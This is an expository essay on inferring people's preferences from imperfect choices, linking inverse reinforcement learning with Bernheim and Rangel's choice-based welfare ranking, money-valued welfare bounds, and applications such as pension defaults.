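# Set-valued reward inference and choice-based welfare bounds

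## Inferring what people want from what they choose

Welfare economists judge whether a change, such as a new tax or a different default on a pension form, leaves people better off. For more than half a century, they have taken people's own choices as the main evidence. Machine-learning researchers build value learners, which are AI systems that infer what people want from their behaviour and act on the result. Both jobs are much harder because people don't reliably choose what is best for them. The order of a menu or the wording of a question can change what someone picks, and when it does, their choices alone are not enough to determine what they want. The problem in both fields is whether an observer who does not know how rational a person is can still say which outcomes are better for that person, and act on it safely.

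One branch of econometrics estimates preferences from sequences of choices, and one branch of machine learning infers goals from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both. Researchers in the two fields came to the problem separately but arrived at closely similar mathematics and met the same obstacle, which is that several different accounts of what a person wants can explain the same behaviour. They also usually start by assuming that the person maximises something, which is the assumption in doubt here.

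### Preferences, utility and reward

A preference relation is a set of comparisons of the form "x is at least as good as y for this person". It is complete if at least one such comparison holds between any two options. Someone who can rank tea, coffee and water has complete preferences over those drinks. Someone torn between two careers, who thinks neither that one is better nor that they are equally good, has incomplete preferences over careers. Collins points out in *Rationality* that this differs from indifference, because an indifferent person can flip a coin and be equally satisfied either way.

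An observer's knowledge of someone's preferences can also be incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who is choosing among five objects and knows that she prefers A to the rest, so she never needs to rank the other four. An observer who has only seen her take A cannot tell whether she has a complete ranking that one more question would reveal or has no complete ranking at all.

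A utility function represents a preference relation by assigning higher numbers to better options, such as 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water. Only the order matters here, so 9, 4 and 1 would do equally well. Over a finite list of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). Any two numbers can be compared, so no single utility function can represent incomplete preferences, but several functions together can. For example, one career might score 3 for pay and 1 for meaning, another 1 for pay and 3 for meaning, and a third 0 for both. Both scores put the first two careers above the third, but they rank the first two in opposite orders. The unanimity ranking places x above y only if every candidate function does.

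A reward function assigns each situation and action a number for how good it is for the person observed. Rewards add up over time, whereas utility, as used above, scores whole outcomes. In chess the reward is known to be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Researchers try to infer rewards because nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table well, let alone for a good working life. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that a single reward function presupposes complete preferences, and they suggest representing utility with several numbers or with intervals instead. A set of reward functions is one way to do this, although most researchers who work with such sets still assume that one member is the true reward function.

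### Decision processes and policies

To infer a reward, the observer needs a description of what the person could have done, usually a Markov decision process without a reward. It lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the starting situation, and the probability that each action leads to each next situation. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present situation and action. Most versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now.

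Take a person with two situations, home and office. At home she can stay or go to work. At the office she can only work, and she remains there. A policy is a rule that says what she does in each situation, for example "at home, go". (Economists also use the word for government measures such as taxes; below it always means a decision rule.)

A policy is easiest to score through its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each situation and action:

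$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big]$$

With γ = 0.9, the first step has weight 0.1, the second 0.09, the third 0.081, and all the weights sum to 1. If she goes to work, 0.1 of her discounted time is spent going and 0.9 working. If she stays, all of it is spent staying. A policy's score is the sum of each share times its reward. If the rewards are 0.5 for staying, 0 for going and 1 for working, then going to work scores 0.9 and staying scores 0.5. A policy's regret is how much less it scores than the best available policy, so staying has a regret of 0.4 and going to work has none.

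Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards: the observer sees the policy and looks for the reward. If she goes to work, and the observer assumes that she chose perfectly, all he learns is that

$$0.1\,R(\text{go}) + 0.9\,R(\text{work}) \ \ge\ R(\text{stay}).$$

The rewards above satisfy this. So do rewards of 0 for going, 0.6 for working and 0.5 for staying, which give going a score of 0.54. So does a reward of zero for everything, which makes all choices equally good. These differences are harmless if the observer only wants to predict that she will go, but they matter when a value learner can change her options. If it could make staying at home worth 0.7, going would still be better for her under the first set of rewards, but staying would be better under the second.

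Ng and Russell (2000) introduced this form of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They described the full set of rewards for which an observed policy is optimal, then used a rule of thumb to pick the reward that most sharply separates that policy from others. Much later work has also returned a single reward, which can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a route preference model with 360 million parameters that Google researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips and that improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But a wrong guess about someone's taste in roads does little harm, and the traveller can ignore the suggestion.

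### Behaviour models

The inequality above rested on a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how the woman's reward produces her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call such a model a planner, a function that takes in a reward and outputs a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes.

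*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes three standard models of how people choose. In the simplest, the person always acts optimally. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, she makes random mistakes, and worse mistakes are less likely. In the third, she balances reward against keeping her behaviour as random as possible. This roughly represents avoiding plans that one slip would ruin, as when a traveller takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with tight connections.

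Boltzmann rationality is the most common of these in work on AI alignment. In a single choice, the probability that a person picks option c is proportional to exp(β·U(c)), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how rational she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. If she is choosing between x and y, x is better by 1 unit, and β is 1, she picks x about 73% of the time.

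An observer who sees her pick x 73% of the time cannot infer the gap in value between x and y without knowing β. A gap of 1 with β = 1 fits the figure, and so does a gap of 0.1 with β = 10. In the first case she cares more about the difference but chooses less carefully. If β may be negative, a gap of −1 with β = −1 also fits, which would mean that y is the better option and she tends to pick the worse one. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer cannot rule this out from behaviour alone, even by favouring simple explanations.

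Many human mistakes are also systematic rather than random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring, all of which push choices in a particular direction. Someone who means to save but puts it off every month makes the same mistake each time. An observer using the Boltzmann model will take the repetition as evidence that she prefers not to save, and more months of data will make him more confident. Skalse and Abate also show that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

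### Partial identification

Econometricians call an unknown "partially identified" when data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values rather than a single one. The standard illustration is a survey with missing answers, which Dominitz and Manski (2024) work through for election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*.

Suppose a pollster puts a yes-or-no question to a random sample, 20% do not answer, and 60% of those who do answer say yes. Write q for the unknown share of yes among the silent. The share of yes in the whole population is

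$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times q = 0.48 + 0.2\,q.$$

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the true share lies between 48% and 68%. The interval is 20 points wide because 20% of people did not answer.

Polling more people barely reduces the worst-case error. If the pollster reports the midpoint, 58%, Dominitz and Manski's formula, which covers both chance variation in the sample and the missing answers, gives a worst-case error of 10.08 points with a thousand respondents and 10.00 with a hundred thousand. The larger sample nearly eliminates chance variation, but the uncertainty about the fifth who did not answer remains. Nonresponse can be much higher in real polls. A *New York Times* and Siena College poll in mid-2024 reached about 1.4% of the voters it tried and reported a margin of error of 2.8 points. If we assume nothing about the voters it did not reach, the interval for Donald Trump's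 share of the two-candidate vote runs from below 1% to above 99%.

That interval is too wide to be useful as a forecast. To narrow it, the pollster must either make an assumption or find a different kind of data, such as records on people who refused to answer. In the 20% example, suppose he assumes that between 40% and 80% of those who didn't answer would say yes. The interval then narrows to 56–64%. If he assumes that they are just like the people who answered, it narrows to a single value, 60%. But stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski (2003) calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*.

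Inferring what people want from their choices has the same structure as the poll. The observed choices correspond to the answers received, and the behaviour model corresponds to the assumption about people who didn't respond. Fixing β at a convenient value gives the observer a precise reward, just as the pollster's assumption gives him 60%. Scientists often defend such assumptions by appealing to simplicity. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, replies that he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and that a decision maker can act without accepting any one hypothesis. This matters when the candidate rewards recommend different actions, as the two in the office example do, but if they all recommend the same action, picking one doesn't affect the decision.

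### Two ways to avoid guessing

One response, from economics, is to define welfare by choice itself and make no claim about hidden goals behind it. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, and leave the pair unranked if her choices conflict. Suppose a canteen customer takes fruit when fruit comes first in the line and cake when cake does, and never takes dry toast when either is on offer. Fruit and cake both rank above toast, but neither ranks above the other. The order of the line is a frame, a feature of how a choice is presented or timed that may change the choice but is not counted as part of the options.

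The other response, from inverse reinforcement learning, is to keep every reward that fits. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for people who choose imperfectly. For each person observed, the analyst declares a suboptimality tolerance, which is an upper limit on that person's regret under the true reward, and keeps every reward under which the person's regret is within the limit. In the office example, suppose going is worth 0 and working and staying are worth 0.5 each. Going then has a regret of 0.05, so the analyst would reject this reward if she required perfect choice but would keep it with a tolerance of 0.1.

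With either method there are three things to watch: what the analyst assumes, what the method ranks, and what happens as data are added.

Both methods make assumptions about error. Bernheim and Rangel's method needs no behaviour model, but the analyst has to decide which features of a choice are frames and which choice situations to accept as guidance about welfare (the welfare-relevant domain). Excluding situations in which the customer was confused or manipulated requires a judgement about when people choose badly. Kim and colleagues' method needs no formula for how mistakes arise, but it needs the tolerance, a number for how badly someone chooses, which is hard to estimate from that person's choices alone. The analyst also has to fix a scale for rewards before the tolerance has any meaning, since doubling every reward doubles every regret.

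Bernheim and Rangel rank options directly. A set of rewards gives a ranking only once the analyst adds a rule for using it, and unanimity is the cautious rule. Either way, some pairs stay unranked, which limits how far a ranking can guide action. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, split decisions under uncertainty into two steps. The first, which almost everyone accepts, is to discard any action if another does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. Suppose the two non-zero rewards in the office example were the only candidates. If a value learner could make staying at home worth 0.95, staying would beat going under both rewards, and the learner could help her stay without knowing which reward was true. At 0.7, the two rewards rank staying and going differently. The second step is to choose among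 the remaining actions, and there is no single best rule for doing so.

New data have opposite effects on the two methods. Bernheim and Rangel's ranking must hold in every situation in the domain where both options are available, so adding a situation can remove comparisons but can never create one between options that were already unranked. They warn that in a domain covering every conceivable situation, choices might conflict so often that they would be almost useless as a guide. Adding demonstrations can shrink Kim and colleagues' set of rewards but never enlarge it, and the rewards that remain may agree on more. Observing the same behaviour again under the same tolerance changes nothing, much as in the survey. If the declared tolerance is too strict, so that the person chooses worse than the analyst allowed, the analyst rules out the true reward, and no later demonstration can restore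 it.

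## Ranking options only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel defer to people's choices simply because they are choices, whereas some economists do so because they think choices reveal what a person really wants. So when the canteen customer's choices between fruit and cake conflict, Bernheim and Rangel don't have to decide which one expressed her true taste.

### Menus, frames and the ranking

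A choice situation is a pair (X, f), where X is the menu of available options and f is the frame. The options can be goods, but also lotteries or whole paths of spending over a lifetime. Write C(X, f) for the option the person chooses in that situation, or the options if she would be willing to take any of several. The analyst then fixes the welfare-relevant domain G, the set of situations whose choices will count. The unambiguous choice relation P* is

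$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,f)\ \text{ for every } (X,f)\in G \text{ with } x,y\in X.$$

This is the rule from the canteen example in symbols. The person doesn't have to choose x every time, since a larger menu may contain something she likes more than either.

Bernheim and Rangel assume that every finite menu appears in the domain with at least one frame, and that the person always chooses something (taking nothing can be one of the options). If her choices pass the usual tests of consistency and don't depend on the frame, P* is the same as the ordinary ranking that economists infer from choices.

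Suppose an employee can pay 12% of her salary into a pension (plan A), 6% (plan B) or nothing (plan C). Her employer has several versions of the sign-up form. One shows the pension that each plan would eventually pay, and on that form she ranks the plans A, B, C. Another shows how much take-home pay each plan would leave her, and there she ranks them B, A, C. On a third form, which puts the rules of the scheme in small print, she ranks them C, B, A. The plans are the same on all three forms, so the form is the frame. Her choices from each menu are:

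| Menu | Frame 1 (future pension) | Frame 2 (take-home pay) | Frame 3 (small print) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | B | B |
| A, C | A | A | C |
| B, C | B | B | C |
| A, B, C | A | B | C |

If the domain contains only frames 1 and 2, she never chooses C when A or B is available, so A P* C and B P* C. She chooses A over B in frame 1 and B over A in frame 2, so neither ranks above the other. By this standard, an employer who moved her from C to A or B would make her better off, but one who moved her from A to B could not say whether he had helped.

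Adding frame 3 removes the two comparisons that frames 1 and 2 supported, because she chooses C over both A and B there. Her choices between A and B still conflict, so P* is now empty. She picked A over C in two of the three frames, but the definition ranks A above C only if she never picks C over A.

Ranking options only where choices agree means discarding a two-to-one majority. Bernheim and Rangel consider following the majority instead, but see two problems. First, an analyst can multiply frames at will, for example by printing frame 1 in ten colours, so a count of frames means little. Counting how often people meet each frame in daily life could give a different answer. Second, people may choose best in a rare frame, if it is the only one that explains the options clearly.

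### Why the ranking never runs in a circle

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never ranks options in a cycle, however erratic the employee's choices are. A ranking that put A above B, B above C and C above A would be useless for advice, because whichever of the three she had, another would count as an improvement.

Suppose P* did run in that circle, and all three plans were on one menu. She can't choose B, because she never chooses B when A is available. Likewise, she can't choose C because B is available, and she can't choose A because C is. But the menu is in the domain and she always chooses something, so the circle is impossible. The same argument works for a circle of any length.

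P* can contain a cycle if the domain leaves out the full menu. Suppose someone chooses A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from A and C. If the domain contains only these pairs, A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. If she also chooses A when all three are on offer, C no longer ranks above A, because she has chosen A with C available. This removes the cycle. A still ranks above B and B above C, but A and C are unranked, since P* need not be transitive.

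Bernheim and Rangel's full theorem also covers a weaker comparison, on which x is at least as good as y if, whenever both are available and she would choose y, she would be equally willing to choose x. A chain of these comparisons can't form a cycle if at least one of them is a P* comparison. So a person who follows the ranking can't end up back where she started after a series of trades, each for something at least as good and at least one for something strictly better.

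It also follows that every finite menu contains at least one option with nothing ranked above it.

### Why no sharper ranking respects every choice

Bernheim and Rangel show that any rule that also compares A and B would have to overrule the employee. A ranking overrules a choice if it places another available option above the one she chose in an accepted situation. Many rankings never do this, including the empty ranking, which compares nothing. Bernheim and Rangel's second main result is that P* is the most discerning of these rankings, meaning that it contains every comparison that any of the others makes.

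To see why, suppose a ranking Q never overrules her but places x above y when P* does not. Then she must have chosen y in some accepted situation where x was available. Q overrules her in that situation, which contradicts the assumption. So Q can't contain any comparison that P* lacks. In the pension example, an analyst who ranks A above B because people ought to save more overrules her choice of B in frame 2.

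*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim 2016) shows that P* is the only welfare ranking that meets three conditions. The ranking has no cycles, it places x above y whenever she never chooses y with x available, and it never places an available option above one she chose in the domain. The second condition forces the ranking to include every comparison in P*, and the third excludes all others. The first then follows from the assumption about menus.

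The requirement that no chosen option be improvable is the most open to dispute. P* meets it by definition. Her choice of B in frame 2 would be improvable only if A or C ranked above B, which would require that she never choose B when that plan is available. But she did choose B with both available. With frames 1 and 2 in the domain, C is improvable on the full menu, but A and B are not. If frame 3 is added, C isn't improvable either. The result is therefore not evidence that people choose well. An analyst can improve on a person's own choices only in situations left out of the domain.

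Bernheim defends the ban on the grounds that the analyst removes every identifiable mistake from the domain before building the ranking, so any choice he can show to be a mistake should already be gone. This is reasonable for mistakes that leave evidence, but a bad choice that leaves none stays in the domain and counts as unimprovable. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, discuss an alternative in which the analyst assigns each remaining choice a probability of being a mistake and calculates the expected effect on welfare. That would give a definite answer even where choices conflict, but it assumes that the person has one true preference that her choices can fail to reflect.

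An option can also be unimprovable on a menu from which a person never chooses it. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper, loosely based on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, who takes strawberry jam whenever only one other flavour is on the shelf but buys nothing when there are thirty. Buying nothing might be best for him, since he chose it. Strawberry might also be best, since he chooses it over each alternative when the choice is less overwhelming. Under P*, both options are unimprovable.

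### Deleting suspect choices

The pension ranking is empty with three frames but not with two. Deleting situations can only add comparisons, so an analyst who wants a particular answer can easily get it by choosing which frames to delete. If he keeps only frame 1, A comes out best, and if he keeps only frame 3, C does. He needs a reason for each deletion that doesn't depend on the answer.

He might ask the employee which form to trust. But her answer would be one more choice involving the same three plans, and adding it to the domain can't sharpen the ranking. To let her answer settle the matter, he would have to delete the form she rejected, which assumes that her choices between forms should count for more than her choices on them. He could ask her which of those two kinds of choice should count for more, but that answer would be another choice with the same problem, and so would every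 later one.

Another idea is to keep a set of choices that are consistent with one another and drop the rest as anomalies. Bernheim and Rangel find this useful in some settings, but any choice is consistent when taken alone, and each of the three frames here gives a consistent ranking. Keeping only choices between pairs removes the larger menus from the domain, but the proof that P* has no cycles depends on those menus.

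They favour testing whether the person misperceived the menu. If she thought she was choosing from a different set of options than the one she faced, the analyst should delete the situation. She may have overlooked some of the options, forgotten a relevant fact, misjudged what an option would lead to, or been slow to learn from experience. The evidence that she misperceived the menu has to come from something other than her choices. In one of their examples, a man picks x when someone describes the options aloud and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should be guided by his choice of x.

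Suppose the small print in frame 3 says that employees can withdraw their savings at any time, but the employee missed it and thought the money would be locked away until she was 65. She was then choosing between locked plans that nobody had offered her, so the analyst deletes frame 3, and A and B rank above C again. A and B remain unranked against each other, because she understood the options in frames 1 and 2 and those frames stay. If she had read the small print correctly and still wanted to keep all her pay, frame 3 would stay in the domain and P* would stay empty.

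Evidence of misperception is often incomplete. Bernheim and Rangel would let the analyst mark a situation as provisionally suspect and show the ranking with and without it, so that anyone who disagrees can see which results depend on excluding it. The approach leaves too few choices to work with when nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia or very young children. For these cases, they suggest using the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound, which they accept is paternalism.

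### From choices to judgments

Bernheim wrote in 2016 that he no longer fully agreed with all his earlier positions. He kept P* and the two steps of choosing a domain and then ranking options, but he changed the reason for deferring to choices. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) had left that reason open: choices might be good proxies for well-being, deferring to them might lead to better government, or they might simply deserve respect. In 2016 he based the method on a person's judgment of her own well-being.

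Bernheim separates direct judgments, about things people want for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means of getting them. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She misremembers and thinks the yellow box holds bananas, which she likes better than apples, so she takes it. Had she looked inside, she would have taken the apples. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics gives us grounds to doubt misinformed indirect judgments, such as Norma's choice of box, but no grounds to doubt direct judgments, such as her taste in fruit. An analyst who thinks Norma ought to prefer pears merely disagrees with her about what is good. This is why misperception should be the test for deleting a choice.

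He counts a choice as a mistake if it meets two conditions. First, the person misunderstands her options or their consequences, given the information she has, which he calls characterization failure. Second, she would choose something else from the same menu in a situation where she did understand them. If Norma prefers pears to apples, her faulty memory did no harm, so taking the yellow box was not a mistake. This definition avoids the circularity he finds in much of the field, where economists identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences but infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes.

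He illustrates the test with two investments. One invests $10 at 6% a day, compounded for 15 days, and the other pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth the same to within a few cents. If someone would pay more for one than for the other, their choices depend on the frame, but that doesn't show which valuation is wrong, or that either is. If they also fail a test on compound interest, the analyst has grounds to delete their choices about the compounding investment and keep those about the stated $24.

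Bernheim also doubts that people already have a complete set of true preferences. He thinks they weigh the different aspects of their lives only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weights can change with the context. Frame 1 may make the employee think harder about old age and frame 2 about this month's rent, without either being a mistake. So a conflict between two choices is not in itself evidence of an error.

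This sets a demanding standard of proof. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found in 2009 that shoppers buy less when the price tag includes sales tax than when the shop adds it at the till. The researchers treated purchases made without the tax on the tag as mistakes. Bernheim objects that they assumed this without proving it. The researchers' own survey found that shoppers knew about the tax, and seeing it on the tag might make people mind the payment more. A stricter standard keeps more conflicting choices in the domain, so P* can compare fewer options. Bernheim accepts that the ranking may provide little guidance when conflicts are widespread, and he thinks it more honest to admit this than to invent a resolution.

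Bernheim and Taubinsky apply the same reasoning to weakness of will. Someone who plans in January to save and then spends the money in June may understand both options. To call the spending a mistake, the analyst has to assume that the January plan expressed her real aim, but her aim may have changed by June. Without evidence that she misunderstood something, the analyst keeps both choices in the welfare analysis. The method therefore doesn't detect procrastination, which many people regard as the clearest case of choosing badly.

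Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, defends the broader charge that most work of this kind tacitly assumes an "inner rational agent" for which psychology offers no support. The charge applies only in part to Bernheim's revised position, which doesn't require consistent preferences beneath the choices. But the analyst still needs to know what a person would choose if she understood her options, and can only estimate this for people who never do.

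### What the analyst has to supply

Besides the domain, the method needs a line between options and frames. If every detail of a situation counted as part of the option, "plan A chosen on form 1" and "plan A chosen on form 2" would be different things. No option would appear in two situations, so choices would never conflict, but they would give no guidance either. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what changes when someone else makes the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The form the employee reads and the moment she decides no longer apply if her employer enrols her directly, so they belong to the frame. Other analysts may draw the line elsewhere and get a different ranking from the same choices.

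The line is hardest to draw when people care about the act of choosing. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, use an example from Koszegi and Rabin in which a woman divides a sum of money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she would feel guilty keeping it all, but she would be delighted if someone else decided to give her everything. None of her choices can reveal this, because she would feel responsible for the result even if she could hand the decision to someone sure to favour her. Suppose her utility is U(X, x), which depends on both the menu X and the option x she picks from it. Adding any function W(X) changes how well off she is with each menu but not what she picks from it, so we can't infer from her choices which menu is better for her.

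They tested whether this matters in an online experiment on sharing money. Participants benefited more from the same division when a computer picked it than when they picked it themselves, and the gap was larger for unequal divisions. Their own choices therefore exaggerated how much they would gain from a more equal division imposed on them. They propose asking people what feelings they expect from each option, such as guilt or financial satisfaction, and estimating from people's choices how much weight each feeling carries. In 2008 Bernheim used a nearly identical example to argue for defining welfare by choice itself instead of inferring well-being from choices. By 2024 he and his co-authors were treating such a case as one in which choices alone give the wrong answer.

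The analyst also has to know what the person would choose from every finite menu. Three plans make only four menus with two or more options, but ten plans make 1,013, and P* depends on her choice from each menu in every frame that the domain pairs with it. Nobody observes all these choices, so Bernheim and Taubinsky allow the analyst to fill the gaps by extrapolating from the choices he has seen or by fitting a model of how she decides. The method can therefore still need models of behaviour, but only to predict what she would choose. The analyst can check such a prediction by offering her the menu, which he can't do for a claim about what she really wants.

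Gaps that he leaves unfilled in the choice data bias P* toward ranking too many pairs of options. If she would choose y over x in some accepted situation that he has never observed, he will see no contradiction and may rank x above y. A value learner that relied on this ranking would act with more confidence than her choices justify.

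## Welfare bounds in money and how tight they are

The unambiguous choice relation P* can rank one option above another, but it doesn't measure how much better the first one is, which a government needs to know if it wants to tax something to pay for roads. Economists usually express gains and losses in money, and when a person's choices conflict, the amount becomes an interval. In Bernheim's simplest case, the least that someone will accept for an object varies between $3 and $5 depending on the frame, and the analyst has no grounds to delete any of these choices. Bernheim concludes that owning the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her.

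### Two amounts of compensation

The compensating variation of a change is the smallest payment that would make a person willing to accept it. If her choices conflict, "willing" has two readings. The payment might have to be so large that she would unambiguously choose the new situation over the old one. Or it might only have to be large enough that she would no longer unambiguously choose the old one. Bernheim and Rangel define an amount for each reading. Write x for anything she would choose in the old situation and y(m) for anything she would choose in the new one after receiving a payment m. Then

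$$\text{CV-A}=\inf\{m : y(m')\,P^*\,x \ \text{ for all } m'\ge m\},$$

$$\text{CV-B}=\sup\{m : x\,P^*\,y(m') \ \text{ for all } m'\le m\}.$$

By the standard of P*, she is better off than before with any payment above CV-A, worse off with any payment below CV-B, and ambiguously affected by payments in between. CV-A is defined over all larger payments and CV-B over all smaller ones because, without further assumptions, one payment might be enough to compensate her while a slightly larger one might not.

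A change of frame alone always has an ambiguous effect on welfare. If a new pension form moves an employee from plan A to plan B, P* ranks neither plan above the other, because she has chosen each with the other available. CV-B is therefore at most zero and CV-A is at least zero, so the interval always contains zero. A pure nudge changes only how options appear, so an analyst can't use P* to show that it helped anyone without first finding a reason to delete one of the frames.

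### A price rise, worked through

Bernheim and Rangel illustrate the interval with a pattern that Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec described in 2003 as coherent arbitrariness. Drawing someone's attention to a number changes how much she will pay for a good, but as long as the number stays the same, her choices are consistent. Her utility is

$$U(y,z\mid d)=y+d\,v(z),$$

where y is the money she has left for other things, z is the quantity of the good she buys, and d is the frame, which makes the good seem more or less valuable. (This d has nothing to do with the occupancy measure.) If the welfare-relevant domain pairs every menu with every d in some range, one bundle ranks above another exactly when it gives higher utility at both ends of the range. The values in between add nothing, because utility changes along a straight line as d changes.

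Let v′(z) = 10 − z, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. She buys until the last unit is worth its price, which means d(10 − z) = p. The frame is d = 1 both before and after the price rise, but d can range from 0.8 to 1.2. When the price goes up from 4 to 6, her purchases fall from 6 units to 4. Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 5 gives the loss, judged from any frame d, as

$$m(d)=(p_1-p_0)\,z_1+\int_{z_1}^{z_0}\big[d\,v'(z)-p_0\big]\,dz.$$

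The first term is the extra money she pays for the units she still buys. The second is what the units she gives up were worth to her beyond their old price. With these numbers,

$$m(d)=2\times 4+\int_4^6\big[d(10-z)-4\big]\,dz=8+10d-8=10d.$$

We can check this from her spending, which is 24 both before and after the rise. She therefore loses only two units of the good, which together are worth 10d. This makes CV-B 8, at d = 0.8, and CV-A 12, at d = 1.2. The conventional calculation, which uses only her demand at d = 1, gives 10.

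The interval is 10 times as wide as the range of d, so it narrows as the frames matter less. In the last column below, we assume that the whole price rise is a tax of 2 per unit, which raises 8 on the four units she buys.

| Range of d | Her loss | Her loss minus the tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 8 to 12 | 0 to 4 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 9 to 11 | 1 to 3 |
| 0.99 to 1.01 | 9.9 to 10.1 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
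| 1 only | 10 | 2 |

Bernheim and Rangel prove in general that their measures approach the standard ones as behavioural anomalies shrink, so an analyst who ignores small framing effects will make only a small error. But the table shows that what counts as small depends on the question. Varying d by 20% in either direction changes her loss by 20% but changes the net cost of the tax by 100%. At d = 1.2, the net cost is twice the conventional figure. At d = 0.8 it is zero, because 5 units would have been best for her at the old price, and the tax moves her from one unit above that to one unit below.

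With the same numbers, the welfare effect of a change of frame is ambiguous. If the price stays at 4 and the frame moves from d = 1 to d = 0.8, she buys 5 units instead of 6. She saves 4 and gives up a unit worth between 3.6 and 5.4 (4.5d, for d from 0.8 to 1.2), so she is somewhere between 0.4 better off and 1.4 worse off.

These amounts don't always add up over a series of changes. If the price rises from 4 to 6 and then falls back to 4, CV-A is 12 for the rise and −8 for the fall, since 8 is the most an official could take back while still leaving her unambiguously better off from the lower price. Compensating her for each step separately would leave her 4 ahead, even though the price ends where it started. Bernheim and Rangel don't see this as a problem and recommend calculating one payment for the whole series, which here is zero.

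### What real choices rank without a model

Theorem 5 requires more than observed purchases. The analyst may have seen what she buys at d = 1, but to get 8 and 12 he has to know what she would have paid for the fifth and sixth units in two frames she was never in. He can fill such gaps by extrapolating or fitting a model. Bernheim also suggests running an experiment or predicting choices from other data, such as how satisfied people say they are. Experiments avoid strong assumptions but can be expensive or impractical.

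Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how many pairs of options P* ranks in two sets of real choices. They used no model of utility or bias and deleted no choices.

The first set came from an experiment by Manzini and Mariotti, in which 102 students chose between payment plans. Every plan paid €48 in instalments over nine months, but the payments could rise, fall, stay level or jump at the end. Each student chose from every possible menu in two groups of four plans, which made 22 choices. Of the 102 students, 54 made conflicting choices. For those 54, P* still ranked an average of 9.6 of the 12 pairs of plans, or 80%. None had a complete ranking, about half were one pair short, and 9% had half the pairs or fewer. On average, 1.32 plans per menu had no other plan ranked above them, so the analyst could usually name a single best plan.

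The second data set was ten years of scanned grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. All of them made some conflicting choices, yet P* ranked 99.2% of the pairs of grocery bundles that each person had bought.

The grocery figure is less impressive than it looks, because contradictions probably had little chance to appear. Each shopper's purchases made 7,140 pairs, the number that 120 bundles give. If each bundle was bought only once, as that fixed count suggests, at most two purchases could provide evidence about any pair. The analyst also never saw most of the possible menus, so P* could contain cycles, and it did for 19% of these shoppers. Bouacida and Martin also tried a more cautious relation, Nishimura's transitive core, which keeps a comparison only if it fits transitively with all the others. It had no cycles and still ranked 98.5% of pairs.

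The students' 80% is better evidence, because the experimenters observed every menu. But neither data set deliberately varied the frame, and a student who saw the same plans on several forms might well have contradicted herself more often. A share of pairs also doesn't measure how much money is at stake. The plans all paid €48, so little was probably at stake in an unranked pair, whereas a great deal could be at stake in a single unranked pair of pension plans.

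An earlier version of *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* reports that P* would give no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of demand, but gives tight predictions for most of the patterns people actually showed. The tightness therefore comes from how these people behaved, so an analyst can't count on it in a new setting.

### Default pension contributions

A 401(k) is an American workplace pension in which employees choose what share of their pay to contribute. Many stay at the default rate their employer sets. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, the first study to apply P* to data, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) asked which default is best for employees.

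The answer depends on why people stay. They may want to avoid the effort of opting out, procrastinate, or not be paying attention, or the default may act as an anchor that shifts their idea of a sensible rate. If opting out takes real effort, that effort is a burden on the employee and belongs to her options. If the default is only an anchor, it belongs entirely to the frame, and changing it has an ambiguous effect by the argument above. An employee might stay at 3% in either case, so observing that choice doesn't distinguish between them.

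Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov gave realistic parameters to models of these different causes and calculated the welfare effects of each default in each model. As Bouacida and Martin point out, this requires assumptions about the form of utility and about which parts of behaviour count as framing. The best default, the size of the gains and the amount of ambiguity varied with the model, with which choices the analyst accepted into the domain, and with features of the plan such as penalties for people who make no active choice.

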